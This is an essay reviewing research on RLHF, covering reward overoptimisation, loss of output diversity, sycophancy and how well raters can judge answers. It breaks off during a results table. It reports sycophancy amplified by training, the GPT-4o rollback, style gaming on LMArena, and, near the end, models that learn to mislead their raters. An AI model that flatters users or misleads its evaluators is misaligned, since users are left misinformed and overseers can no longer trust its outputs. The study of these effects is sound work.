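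Best-of-N doesn't have this problem, because it uses only the order of the scores. A developer with an accurate reward model whose scores barely vary might therefore get better results by picking the highest-scoring of many samples than by training on the scores.

### When do fresh comparisons repair the reward?

Developers can pause training, have raters compare the improved model's answers, update the reward model and continue. This puts excellent answers in front of raters more often. In the percentile example, suppose the first round of training follows a correct ranking with β = 0.05. Answers that match the base model's best 1% then make up 18% of the outputs. Among 100,000 new comparisons, about 3,300 would pair two such answers, compared with about 10 for the base model.

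Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning curve to estimate the benefit of multiple rounds. If k rounds together cover a distance d, the final gain in true reward should be larger by b · d · log k than if one round covered the same distance. At the distance where a single round would peak, four rounds would give about 2.4 times the gain. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, which assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. It also can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds.

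Experiments by Razin and colleagues provide some direct evidence for training a reward model on the language model's own answers. A reward model trained only on comparisons of those answers ranked new pairs of them correctly 66.0% of the time. One trained only on answers from other sources was right 58.7% of the time, and its reward variance was half as large. But the first was less accurate on answers from other sources (63.0% against 76.2%). A reward model trained on a mixture, with three-quarters of the comparisons from the language model's own answers, was almost as accurate as the first on those answers (65.6%) and much more accurate on the others (73.2%). So it seems worthwhile to keep some older or outside comparisons.

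Fresh comparisons correct errors that arise because the model has moved beyond the old data, but not mistakes that raters keep making, such as trusting a false link or marking down an unfamiliar narrator. As the answers improve and the pairs become closer in quality, developers also need more labels for each pair. A random sample could miss a rare answer with far too high a score, so raters should also check the answers that score highest. Aouad and colleagues leave open how much developers could gain by choosing comparisons based on earlier results.

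The timing of rater comparisons also matters, because raters can't correct the ranking of answers that the model no longer gives. Suppose the first reward model reverses the order of the best 10%. After a gentle round of training at β = 0.1, the share of outputs that match the base model's best 1% rises to 3.9%, because even the reversed scores place them above most other answers. Raters who compare 100,000 pairs would see about 7,700 of these outputs and could correct the ranking, but after a hard round at β = 0.01 they would see only about 16.

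## Does optimisation exaggerate what raters like?

Even if a reward model predicts raters' choices perfectly, training on it can make a language model far more one-sided than the raters. Suppose the base model is equally likely to end the story of the bear and the seal with a picnic or with the first snow of winter, and 60% of raters prefer the picnic, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. At β = 0.1, ideal training raises those odds to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so the trained model writes the picnic ending 98.3% of the time.

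### How does a slight preference become near certainty?

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the general result for two answers. After ideal training, each answer's probability is proportional to

π₀(y) · p(y)^(1/β)

where p(y) is the share of raters who prefer that answer to the other. If the base model gives both answers equally often and β is 1, the trained model's outputs split in the same proportions as the raters. But Slocum and colleagues report that developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' shares to a power between 10 and 100.

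| Raters who prefer the less popular answer | Its share of outputs at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 49% | 40% | 1.8% |
| 45% | 45% | 12% | 1 in 520 million |
| 40% | 40% | 1.7% | 1 in 400 million billion |
| 20% | 20% | 1 in a million | less than 1 in 10⁶⁰ |

The KL penalty does little to prevent this. Dropping one of two equally likely answers produces a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69, so the penalty at β = 0.1 is only 0.07. Always writing the picnic ending raises the average reward by 0.20.

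Small preferences also add up over a whole story. Suppose a story has ten independent choices between two options, such as the bear's name or the weather, and 55% of raters prefer one option each time. The base model, which picks both options equally often, makes the popular choice all ten times in about one story in a thousand. If the rewards for the choices simply add together, the ideal model at β = 0.1 does so in 28% of its stories.

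Slocum and colleagues found such repetition when they asked a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained with DPO for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member. The model often reused the same name and relationship, and both stories they print are about a Dr. Amelia looking after her father. The model had already gone through instruction training, so DPO may not have caused all of the repetition.

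### Is the KL penalty to blame?

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead blames the goal of maximising average reward and argues that the KL penalty only opposes the collapse. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, emphasise the base model's own bias. All three explanations fit the same formula:

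trained odds = base odds × (preference odds)^(1/β)

Xiao and colleagues point out that with no penalty, a 51% preference is enough to make the model always give the favoured answer. A penalty with β = 1 does not exaggerate the raters' odds, but training still multiplies them by the base model's odds. If the base model writes the picnic ending 99% of the time and the snow ending 1%, and 60% of raters prefer the snow, the trained model will write the snow ending only 1.5% of the time. In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call "preference collapse", the model virtually disregards some people's preferences, and this can happen even with a perfect reward model.

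As the break-even formula implies, most outputs would still have the snow ending if β were small enough. At β = 0.05, 97% would.

Xiao and colleagues drew two answers to each request and compared their base probabilities in Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. One answer was often vastly more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. The researchers suspect that length partly explains the gap, because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Twenty extra tokens with a probability of one half each make a text about a million times less likely. But there are far more possible long texts than short ones, so long answers can be common as a group even though each is very improbable. The odds between two exact texts therefore exaggerate how uneven the odds are between two kinds of story.

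### What happens to a rare answer of equal merit?

If two answers have the same reward, the preference odds between them are 1, and 1 raised to any power is still 1. Lowering β therefore doesn't help a rare answer against a common one with the same reward, as GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) explain in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They conclude that the usual training objective often has a narrow ideal solution, regardless of the algorithm. This differs from coverage collapse, where training fails to reach the ideal solution.

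If raters liked story D exactly as much as story A, it would stay one-sixtieth as common at every β. Training that eliminated the two weaker stories would only raise D from 1% to 1.6% of outputs. An original story therefore has to be better than the familiar one to become common, even if raters have no typicality bias.

Small errors in a trained reward model can also break exact ties. If the reward model mistakenly scores one of two equally good stories 0.1 higher, ideal training multiplies the odds of producing that story rather than the other by 2.7 at β = 0.1 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.01.

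Rewards that only mark answers right or wrong produce many exact ties. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that as β approaches zero, the ideal solution converges to the base model with its wrong answers filtered out. In his example, a base model gives three correct answers 10%, 22% and 18% of the time and wrong answers the other 50%. The filtered model gives those correct answers 20%, 44% and 36% of the time.

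Real networks may be unable to match the filtered model exactly, so training may have to settle for an approximation. Dymetman compares two. One keeps nearly the right proportions but is correct only 93% of the time, while the other is correct 98% of the time but gives one particular answer 88% of the time. In his example, the second scores better on the training objective once β falls below about 0.064, because the extra correctness outweighs the KL penalty. This toy calculation shows how training could lose variety among equally good answers even though the ideal solution preserves it.

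### When is it right to choose the favourite every time?

If a user wants one answer and raters' preferences track quality, a model should give the preferred answer every time. Suppose 60% of raters spot an arithmetic mistake and choose the correct solution. A model that matched this 60/40 split would give the wrong solution 40% of the time. If each rater independently has a 60% chance of being right, the majority of 101 raters will be right about 98% of the time, so it would be justified for the trained model to give the majority's choice almost every time.

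Slocum and colleagues accept part of this argument. Much of the disagreement in the Anthropic data they used may be random. If so, exaggerating the majority's preference filters out mistakes, as a majority vote does. Xiao and colleagues also want a model to match the spread of preferences only on requests with no single correct answer.

Variety may benefit users who can make several attempts, even when every request has a correct answer. Slocum and colleagues imagine a geometry problem for which 60% of the preferred solutions use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates, but only coordinates will work. A model that kept the 60–40 split would try coordinates at least once in four attempts 87% of the time, compared with 7% for a model that had raised the share of classical constructions from 60% to 98.3%.

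For fiction, the argument depends on how many people are asking. A reader who wants one story loses nothing if the model always writes the best one it can. But if a thousand people make the same request, they will all get nearly the same story, and the 40% who would have preferred the snow will almost never see it.

### Which traits does training amplify?

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact rule for when a trait becomes more common. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. Let g measure any trait of an answer, such as its length, or whether it agrees with the user (1 for yes, 0 for no). After ideal training,

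change in average g = Cov₀(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

Cov₀ is the covariance across the base model's answers, and Z is the average of exp(r/β) across the same answers. The formula follows from the ideal solution, which weights each answer by exp(r/β). A trait therefore grows exactly when it tends to occur in answers with a large weight. If β is large, this is approximately the same as tending to occur in answers with high reward.

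For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the change equals

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the trait's frequency in the base model, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of answers with and without it. In the original example at β = 1, story D had p = 1% and m₁ = 20.1, while the other stories had an average weight of 2.0. With Z = 2.2, the formula gives an increase of 8 percentage points, from 1% to 9%.

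The theorem implies that excellence increases if excellent answers have the larger weights, as does flattery if raters reward it. A trait with no value of its own can also increase because it often accompanies a valuable one. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for best-of-N, where the relevant weight is the answer's reward percentile raised to the power N − 1.

The strength of optimisation can change which trait becomes more common. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which agreeing with the user has a higher average reward, but a few answers that correct the user score much higher still. For example, suppose half of the base model's answers agree with the user and earn a reward of 1. The other half correct the user, but only one correction in a hundred is brilliant and earns 3, while the rest earn 0. At β = 1, ideal training raises agreement from 50% to 70%. With stronger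 optimisation (lower β), agreement becomes less common than in the base model once β is below about 0.445, and it falls to 0.5% at β = 0.2 because most answers are then brilliant corrections. The reverse can also happen if a few flattering answers earn extremely high rewards.

### How do raters' choices reward agreement?

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward for agreement to comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user's false belief and one that corrects it. If the Bradley-Terry model fits, agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrective ones exactly when their average log-odds of winning these comparisons are positive.

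Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still earn less reward on average. Suppose they win 60% of the time in nine-tenths of these comparisons and 1% of the time in the remaining tenth, where the agreement is absurd. They win 54% overall, but their average log-odds of winning, and therefore their average reward advantage, are slightly negative (−0.09).

A rater may prefer an answer that agrees with the user because it seems kinder or because the rater shares the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues therefore suspect that models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the request also judges the answers, but they didn't test this.

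Researchers have tested how often reward models favour agreement with users. They added a mistaken suggestion or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" to factual questions. In one example, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat and suggests that it can. For each request, they generated 128 answers, half from a model instructed to agree and half from a model instructed to be accurate. Three open reward models, all trained on human preferences, scored the answers. On roughly 30–40% of requests, the answers from the model instructed to agree had a higher average reward than those from the model instructed to be accurate. The rate was similar for all three, although the largest had about 17 times as many parameters as the smallest.

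The researchers then had a different model answer the same requests and used best-of-N to select its answers. Choosing from more samples made the selected answers more sycophantic where the reward model had favoured agreement, and less sycophantic where it had favoured correction. The direction is unsurprising because the same reward scores had defined the two groups, but the pattern did hold for a different model's answers. A publicly available version of that model, trained with PPO, was also more sycophantic than its starting point.

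The 30–40% figure may partly reflect differences other than agreement. The two sets of instructions could also have made the agreeing answers more encouraging or less hedged, and the researchers did not control for length. These reward models favoured correction on most requests, so they do not generally prefer agreement.

### Does the reward model add biases of its own?

The theorem takes the reward as given, so it can't show whether an undesirable preference came from raters or from the reward model's errors in predicting what they prefer. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared raters' preferences with those of reward models. They studied length, structure (such as bullet lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they used a language model to rewrite answers to 100 requests, strengthening the feature and changing the rest of the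 answer as little as possible. They then rewrote these answers again to remove the feature, so that both answers in each pair had been rewritten.

Three people judged each pair, and four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters scored the same answers. Averaged over the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Some of that disagreement is probably due to human inconsistency, since three other people might have reached a different majority.

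The reward models preferred the more structured answer 89.5% of the time. People liked structure too, so the two disagreed in only about 15% of cases. For jargon and vagueness, the two disagreed more than half the time, and the reward models favoured both features much more than people did. The reward models chose the sycophantic answer about as often as people did, but often on different requests, so the two disagreed in about 41% of cases.

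Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data. When only one answer used a structured format, it was preferred 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Structured answers may also have been better in other ways, so these figures don't isolate a bias. But if each preference added a constant bonus to the reward, ideal training at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of a structured answer by about 600 and the odds of one with jargon by about 6.

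The reward models seem to have strengthened some of these patterns. In the rewritten pairs, the amount of a feature had an average correlation of −0.12 with human choices, so people slightly disliked it, but +0.36 with one strong reward model's choices. The reward models' preference for structure was mostly one that people share, but they seem to have turned a weak pattern of jargon in the data into a much stronger preference, which people didn't share when they saw jargon in isolation. More labels of the same kind might not fix this if jargon and quality usually occur together in the data.

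When acting as judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the more sycophantic answer roughly 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Replacing human raters with a model can therefore increase a bias.

### What went wrong with GPT-4o?

An update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, reached users on 25 April 2025. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The company's account from that May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, describes several simultaneous changes involving user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

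A small change in how a developer combines rewards can reverse the direction of training. Suppose the main reward scores flattering answers 0.2 lower than honest ones, while the thumbs ratings score them 0.5 higher. If the thumbs ratings have a weight of 0.3, the total reward for flattery is 0.05 lower than for honesty, and training makes flattery rarer. At a weight of 0.5, it is 0.05 higher, and training makes flattery more common.

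Users who rate ChatGPT's replies are judging answers to their own messages, and Shapira and colleagues suspect that this arrangement encourages sycophancy. Before OpenAI released one ChatGPT update, its general tests and trials with a small group of users looked favourable. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test specifically for sycophancy and went ahead. So an update could please users in a trial while making the model worse in a way that OpenAI later judged unacceptable.

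The episode does not prove that thumbs ratings caused the problem. OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish an experiment that removed them one by one. It called its explanation an early assessment and said that memory could make sycophancy worse in some cases. It also said that another reward signal had previously held sycophancy in check, so the case is evidence about how developers combine signals, not evidence that training on human feedback must produce flattery.

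### What did Llama 4 Maverick's votes reward?

The same month, Meta announced that its Llama 4 Maverick model had scored 1,417 on LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site calculates scores by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the votes. Meta's entry ranked second, but it was an experimental chat version rather than the model that Meta released for download. LMArena said that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the entry to optimise for human preference. The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena later added it.

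LMArena also publishes rankings with style control. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang explained the method in 2024 in *Does Style Matter?* They added style differences to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + γ · (style of A − style of B))

Here r is a model's strength, σ is the logistic function, and γ measures how much voters reward features such as length, headings, bold text and lists. Length had by far the largest effect in the analysis. With style control, the experimental Maverick fell from second to fifth, and LMArena said style and tone appeared important to its success.

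The ranking supports the view that style helped the experimental version win votes, but it doesn't show how much of that version's advantage was undeserved. A longer answer may contain more useful information, so style control can remove some real merit. It can also miss features such as a friendly tone or emojis. The fall to fifth place doesn't explain the much larger gap between the experimental and released versions.

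Meta did not publish how it had customised the experimental version, so it is unclear whether RLHF, different example answers or even a different system prompt was responsible. LMArena's first announcement also listed that version as tied for first in creative writing. Its stories may have been better, or voters may have liked its chattier style, and we can't tell which from the votes alone.

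## Have trained models surpassed the people they learned from?

Votes between two models show which one people prefer, but not whether either writes better than a person. The argument that RLHF can take a model past the people it learned from depends on people being able to recognize better writing than they can produce. For example, a rater who could not have written story D may still see that it is better than story A.

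### How far can good judgement go?

Suppose the quality of a model's stories follows a bell curve, and a rater writes about as well as the model does on average. The rater reads 100 of the model's stories and keeps the one that seems best. On average, it will seem 2.5 standard deviations better than a typical story. If ρ is the correlation between the rater's judgments and true quality, the chosen story's true quality will average 2.5ρ standard deviations above the mean.

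With perfect judgement, the rater ends up with a story at a level that beats 99% of the model's stories. If the rater's judgement has a correlation of 0.5 with quality, the figure is 89%, still far better than the rater could usually write. At a correlation of 0.1, it falls to 60%. If the correlation is negative, the rater would do better to pick a story at random, and reading more stories makes the choice worse.

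So the argument works where people can judge well, which varies by task. Anyone can quickly recognize a backflip, but a long proof with one false step may take as much skill to check as to write, and the value of a research idea may depend on an experiment that nobody has run. An answer can also win approval by misleading the rater into thinking it is better than it is.

### How did a robot learn a backflip?

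Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is the clearest example of human judgement replacing demonstration. The robot, Hopper, is a single jointed leg that began by moving randomly. As it trained, a person compared pairs of short clips of its movements. Several reward models learned from these choices, and the software favoured pairs for which the models' predictions differed most. After 900 comparisons, each taking about four seconds, the robot could repeatedly flip backwards and land upright.

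A leg that moves at random would hardly ever land a complete backflip, so the raters probably didn't wait for one. They could prefer a clip in which the leg tipped back a little further, and later one in which it also left the ground. The driving game Enduro gives more direct evidence that raters can reward partial progress. A player moving at random rarely overtakes another car, so the game is hard to learn from its score. Raters tended to reward any progress towards passing, and training on their choices beat the same kind of reinforcement learning on the game's real score. However, another algorithm had done about as well from the score alone.

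The trained robot easily exceeds the untrained robot's average behaviour, and almost certainly the best of any practical number of random attempts. It therefore meets the first two of the four standards, including the one that Yue and colleagues' mathematics models failed. The standard of human writing doesn't apply, because the robot didn't learn from human examples. The robot may also have done something its raters couldn't do by controlling the joints themselves, but the experiment didn't test that.

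Some of the conditions behind this success may not hold for fiction. The researchers gave the feedback on the backflip themselves, so the raters wanted what the developers wanted. People also agree about what a backflip is, and a clip shows whether the robot is getting closer to one. In the game Q*bert, where short clips can be confusing, the player trained on human choices never got past the first level. On Pong, reward models that learned only from early comparisons sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never tried to score, which made rallies very long.

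### Were the summaries better than human ones?

The summarisation experiment tested RLHF on a language task and compared the results with human work. Stiennon and colleagues collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries. Raters wrote down what they understood from each summary before reading the original Reddit post, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed had they known the story. They then compared the summaries on a nine-point scale.

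A larger RLHF model, with 6.7 billion parameters, beat the human summaries about 70% of the time, compared with 61% for the small one. Its summaries were longer, but it still won about 65% of the time after an adjustment for length. When raters scored each summary separately, they gave full marks to 45% of this model's summaries, compared with 23% of the human summaries and 20% of those from a model of the same size trained only by imitation. In the evaluation against human summaries, raters agreed with the researchers 73% of the time, as often as they agreed with each other, so the model doesn't seem to have won by appealing to a taste that the researchers didn't share.

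The human summaries were easy to beat, however. One Reddit user asked for advice about his first ever date and mentioned that he had once had a girlfriend for three years. He summarized this as a "first date after 3 years in a relationship", which readers could easily take to mean he had just left one. In the RLHF model's summary, it was his first ever date and he was cycling to the beach. In a separate test, raters made small improvements to summaries, some by Reddit users and some by a model trained by imitation. Other raters preferred the edited versions about 84% of the time, so the people who judged these summaries could also improve them.

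Results on a set of news articles show that a win over human writing can mean little. Raters gave the human summaries that came with the articles an average of 5.54 out of 7, but they gave the first three sentences of each article 6.23. Most of that lead came from length, and adjusting for it reduced the 6.23 to 5.68. The researchers examined 20 cases in which the article's opening sentences won by at least three points. In 13 of them the human summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that was not in the article. News sites had probably written these summaries as highlights for people who had already read the headline.

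The RLHF summaries of Reddit posts clearly beat the base model's average and the average of the human writing in the data, but they show no sign of surpassing the best of many samples. Stiennon and colleagues found that when best-of-N and reinforcement learning reached the same average reward, raters judged their summaries about equally good, though reinforcement learning needed only one attempt per summary and best-of-N chose from many. No rater wrote summaries to compete with the model, so the study did not test the most ambitious standard, which is whether the model could outwrite its own raters. The study also did not compare the model with one trained on carefully written demonstrations that took as many hours to collect as the raters' choices. Good demonstrations might have achieved a similar gain.

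### How can a model beat the players it imitates?

Even without feedback, a model can surpass the people it imitates if they make different mistakes from one another. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained small language models, with 50 million parameters, on the written moves of games from the website Lichess. The models learned only to predict the next character of the record, and the training data didn't include board positions, the rules or the players' ratings.

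Researchers trained three chess models only on games between players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. They estimated each model's rating from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. The first two models both played at roughly 1500. On this kind of scale, a player rated 450 to 500 points above an opponent is expected to score more than 90% against them, so the first model would have easily beaten the best players in its data.

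The models did this only at a low temperature, a setting that controls how a model picks from its predictions. At a temperature of τ, it chooses each option with a probability proportional to

p^(1/τ)

where p is the probability it learned. At τ = 1 the model imitates its sources faithfully, mistakes included. As τ approaches zero, it always makes the move it considers most likely.

Suppose players find the best move in a position 40% of the time and otherwise make one of six different mistakes, each 10% of the time. A faithful imitator also finds the best move 40% of the time. Lowering the temperature to τ = 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, which raises this to 73%. At τ = 0.1, the model almost always plays the best move. This works like a vote among the players, in which the best move wins because the mistakes are split six ways. Zhang and colleagues prove that in their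 setting a faithful imitator can never beat its best source, because its results are an average of its sources' results.

In one test of the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's top move from 22.6% to 29.6%. The average chance of winning from a position rose by only about two percentage points, but it rose much more in a few critical positions.

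The third model did not surpass the 1500-rated players in its data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a stronger player who makes random mistakes, whereas players rated 1500 share more of their mistakes. A majority vote can't correct a mistake that most of the voters make. The records give their explanation some support, because moves in common positions varied less in the games that included stronger players.

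For the same reason, voting doesn't help a rare good answer. If 60% of players choose a natural but poor move, 35% a decent one and 5% a brilliant one, a temperature of 0.5 cuts the brilliant move's share to about 0.5%. In a story, a low temperature would remove a clumsy sentence, but it would also remove the waiting seal, because hardly anyone would think of that narrator. Typicality bias in RLHF can sharpen the probabilities of whole answers in the same way.

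The chess result shows that a model can beat everyone it learned from without producing anything they would find surprising. Zhang and colleagues say that it offers no evidence of new solutions beyond those of human experts. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, by Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), calls this way of surpassing experts skill denoising and adds two others, skill selection and skill generalisation. In its experiments, models learned from simulated experts with different knowledge, and several kinds of diversity in the data helped the models surpass those experts.

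Removing errors doesn't explain all of the gain in summarisation. Stiennon and colleagues used a temperature of zero for every model in their final evaluation, so the model trained only by imitation already had this advantage. Raters still preferred its summaries to the human ones only 43% of the time. On the news articles, T5 was trained on the human summaries and outscored them, 5.92 to 5.54, but it copied heavily from the articles, and raters liked copying.

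### Do expert and lay readers choose the same prose?

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared models with 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. They asked the writers to imitate 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, with 20 sample passages by each author, a description of the style and a detailed account of what should happen in the passage.

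The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, except for the original passages that the human writers were imitating. Each copy learned to turn a description of a passage into the passage.

The 28 writers also judged the passages, except their own, as did 516 college-educated general readers. For each comparison, they saw one human passage and one model passage in random order, without being told which was which. In one task they chose the better-written passage. In another, they also saw the author's original and chose the passage closer to its style. The study collected 10,920 judgements.

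| Judges and question | Chose the prompted model | Chose the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, better written | 27% | 58% |
| Trained writers, closer in style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers, better written | 57% | 70% |
| General readers, closer in style | 51% | 80% |

The percentages in the first column come from the published odds ratios, which make the differences look larger. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing the model's passage by the odds of choosing the human one, which gives the square of the ordinary odds. For example, an odds ratio of 5.42 means the model's passage was chosen 70% of the time.

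Trained writers usually rejected the prompted models' writing, while a modest majority of general readers thought it better than the human work. If a model could write both kinds of prose, ideal training at β = 0.1 on the general readers' average preference would multiply the odds of the prompted style by about 20, while training on the trained writers' preference would divide them by about 27,000.

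General readers also disagreed with each other. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement about the quality of the prompted passages was 0.08, compared with 0.41 among the trained writers. A large group of such readers can still have a clear average preference, and a reward model would learn it. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a New York Times quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred passages by AI.

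Readers may sometimes have recognised the AI writing even though its source was hidden. Detection software identified 97% of the prompted models' passages as AI writing, and the higher it scored a passage's likelihood of being AI-written, the less the trained writers liked it. They may have disliked the prose itself or penalised anything that sounded like a chatbot. Clichés accounted for about 16% of the link between the software's score and the trained writers' choices. The software identified only 3% of the passages written after fine-tuning, and both groups of readers preferred the AI passages.

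That win came from imitating books, with no raters or reward, so it is not evidence for RLHF. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o on human preferences, and trained writers rejected the prompted version, which kept the usual chat style. The study had no model without preference training, so it can't show whether that training caused the style. Fine-tuning helped about as much for authors who had written little as for those who had written a lot. That would make sense if it helped mainly by removing the model's usual style, though the book passages also taught the model about the author.

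The fine-tuned models did not surpass the people they learned from either. They beat skilled writers at imitating famous authors, but the famous authors themselves did not compete on quality. A 450-word passage is also too short to show much about plot or structure. The instructions had already set out what would happen, so a model that wrote a fine paragraph about a waiting seal did not necessarily come up with the idea of letting the seal tell the story.

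### Do the ideas that look best turn out best?

Unlike fiction, research ideas can be tested by carrying them out. In an earlier study by Si and colleagues, expert reviewers rated a language model's ideas as more novel than those of human experts. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then had researchers turn some of those ideas into finished projects.

Forty-three researchers each carried out one randomly assigned idea. Human experts wrote 19 of the ideas, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the other 24. The ideas concerned language models, in areas such as coding, bias and factual accuracy. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the central method. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote short papers on their results. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas had come from.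 All scores run from 1 to 10.

| Measure | Human ideas, before | Model ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 5.78 | 4.90 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 5.65 | 4.48 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 6.00 | 4.78 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 5.38 | 3.97 | 3.41 |

The model's ideas scored higher than the human ones on every measure before anyone tried them, but lower on every measure afterwards. With only 43 projects, the final differences could be due to chance. It is clearer that the model's ideas dropped more, since their scores fell significantly further than those of the human ideas on all four measures. Careless work is unlikely to explain the larger drop, because both groups of projects received similar scores for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea. However, people spent somewhat less time on the model's ideas,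 94 hours compared with 113.

Reviewers of an untested idea have to guess whether it will work. Si and colleagues found that an idea's scores before and after it was carried out were only weakly related in most cases. For excitement about the model's ideas, the relationship was moderately negative, so ideas that had seemed more exciting tended to become less exciting projects.

The way the system chose its ideas may have contributed to the fall. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the system generated 4,000 initial ideas on each topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. This is close to best-of-N with a model as the judge. Such selection favours good ideas, but also ideas that look better than they are. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.1, the best-looking of 100 answers seems 2.5 standard deviations above average but is only 0.25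 above. Its score would fall sharply once someone measured its true quality. An expert who proposes an idea has seldom picked it from thousands, so selection inflates its initial score less. Si and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

The study doesn't isolate RLHF either, since Claude's developers had trained it in several ways. But it gives a case in which the model's ideas were judged better than the human ones, and the finished projects didn't confirm that judgement. A rater with a few minutes to compare research proposals would have rewarded the model's ideas. A reward based on finished projects might have favoured the human ones, but each label would have taken about 100 hours of work.

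### Does a higher average bring better best works?

A model can win most comparisons with people and still produce fewer exceptional works than they do, just as it can against another model. Suppose story quality is normally distributed, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for human stories, and an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for the model's. A random model story would beat a random human story 67% of the time. But 2.3% of the human stories would score above 2, compared with 0.13% of the model's. If each side entered the best of 100 stories, the human entry would win more than 90% of the time.

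The 67% in this example happens to match a real result. In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, readers judged the fine-tuned model's passage to be better in 67% of comparisons for the typical author. The real spread of quality could be quite different from the one in the example, but we can't estimate it from the data because each fine-tuned model supplied only one passage. For most of those authors, the model's average quality was probably higher than the writers', but its best work could be better or worse than theirs.

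Stiennon and colleagues offer better evidence of improvement at the top, since their model's summaries received full marks nearly twice as often as the human ones. But once a summary of a Reddit post is clear, accurate and complete, it has little room to improve, and raters have no higher mark to give. Fiction has no such limit, and the loss of variety during training could narrow the range of stories from which the best ones come.

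Studies of ideas have begun to compare more than averages. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares the whole distribution of models' ideas with that of ideas in published papers. It also cites evidence that model-written paper reviews focus less on novelty than expert reviews do, which would matter if a developer used models to search for the best ideas.

To test this fairly for fiction, researchers would give human writers, a base model and its RLHF version the same requests, and collect many stories from each. Expert readers would choose the best from each source, and other experts would compare the winners without knowing the source of each. Both groups would need time to reread, because a story like D might only make sense on a second reading. The models in the studies of prose and research ideas date from 2024, so newer ones might do better.

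## What happens when raters cannot tell which answer is better?

Paid raters seldom have time for a second reading, so they may miss story D's narrator and take the absent bear for a mistake.

If raters think a better answer is only as good as a worse one, ideal training leaves the odds between the two answers unchanged. If the better answer looks wrong to raters, training makes it rarer. Suppose raters choose story D over story A 95% of the time if they understand D and 30% of the time if they don't. If one rater in five understands D, it wins 43% of its comparisons with A, and ideal training at β = 0.1 divides the odds of the model producing D rather than A by about 17. If two in five understand it, D wins 56%, and training multiplies those odds by about 11.

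Raters can also prefer a worse answer because it looks better than it is, and training then reinforces it as it would a real improvement. Researchers can measure how often this happens by using questions with known answers.

### Can a model learn to mislead its raters?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models on two tasks and had people judge the results. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Raters could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide. In the programming task, the model wrote a program, and raters had ten minutes to judge it and could run it on their own test cases. The 35 readers and 10 programmers had relevant experience, earned more for correct judgements and didn't know which answers came from the trained model.

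The reading task used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and one on votes from LMArena. For programming there were too few human judgements, so training rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This imitated the raters, who had mostly relied on two or three simple tests in a pilot study.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
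|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
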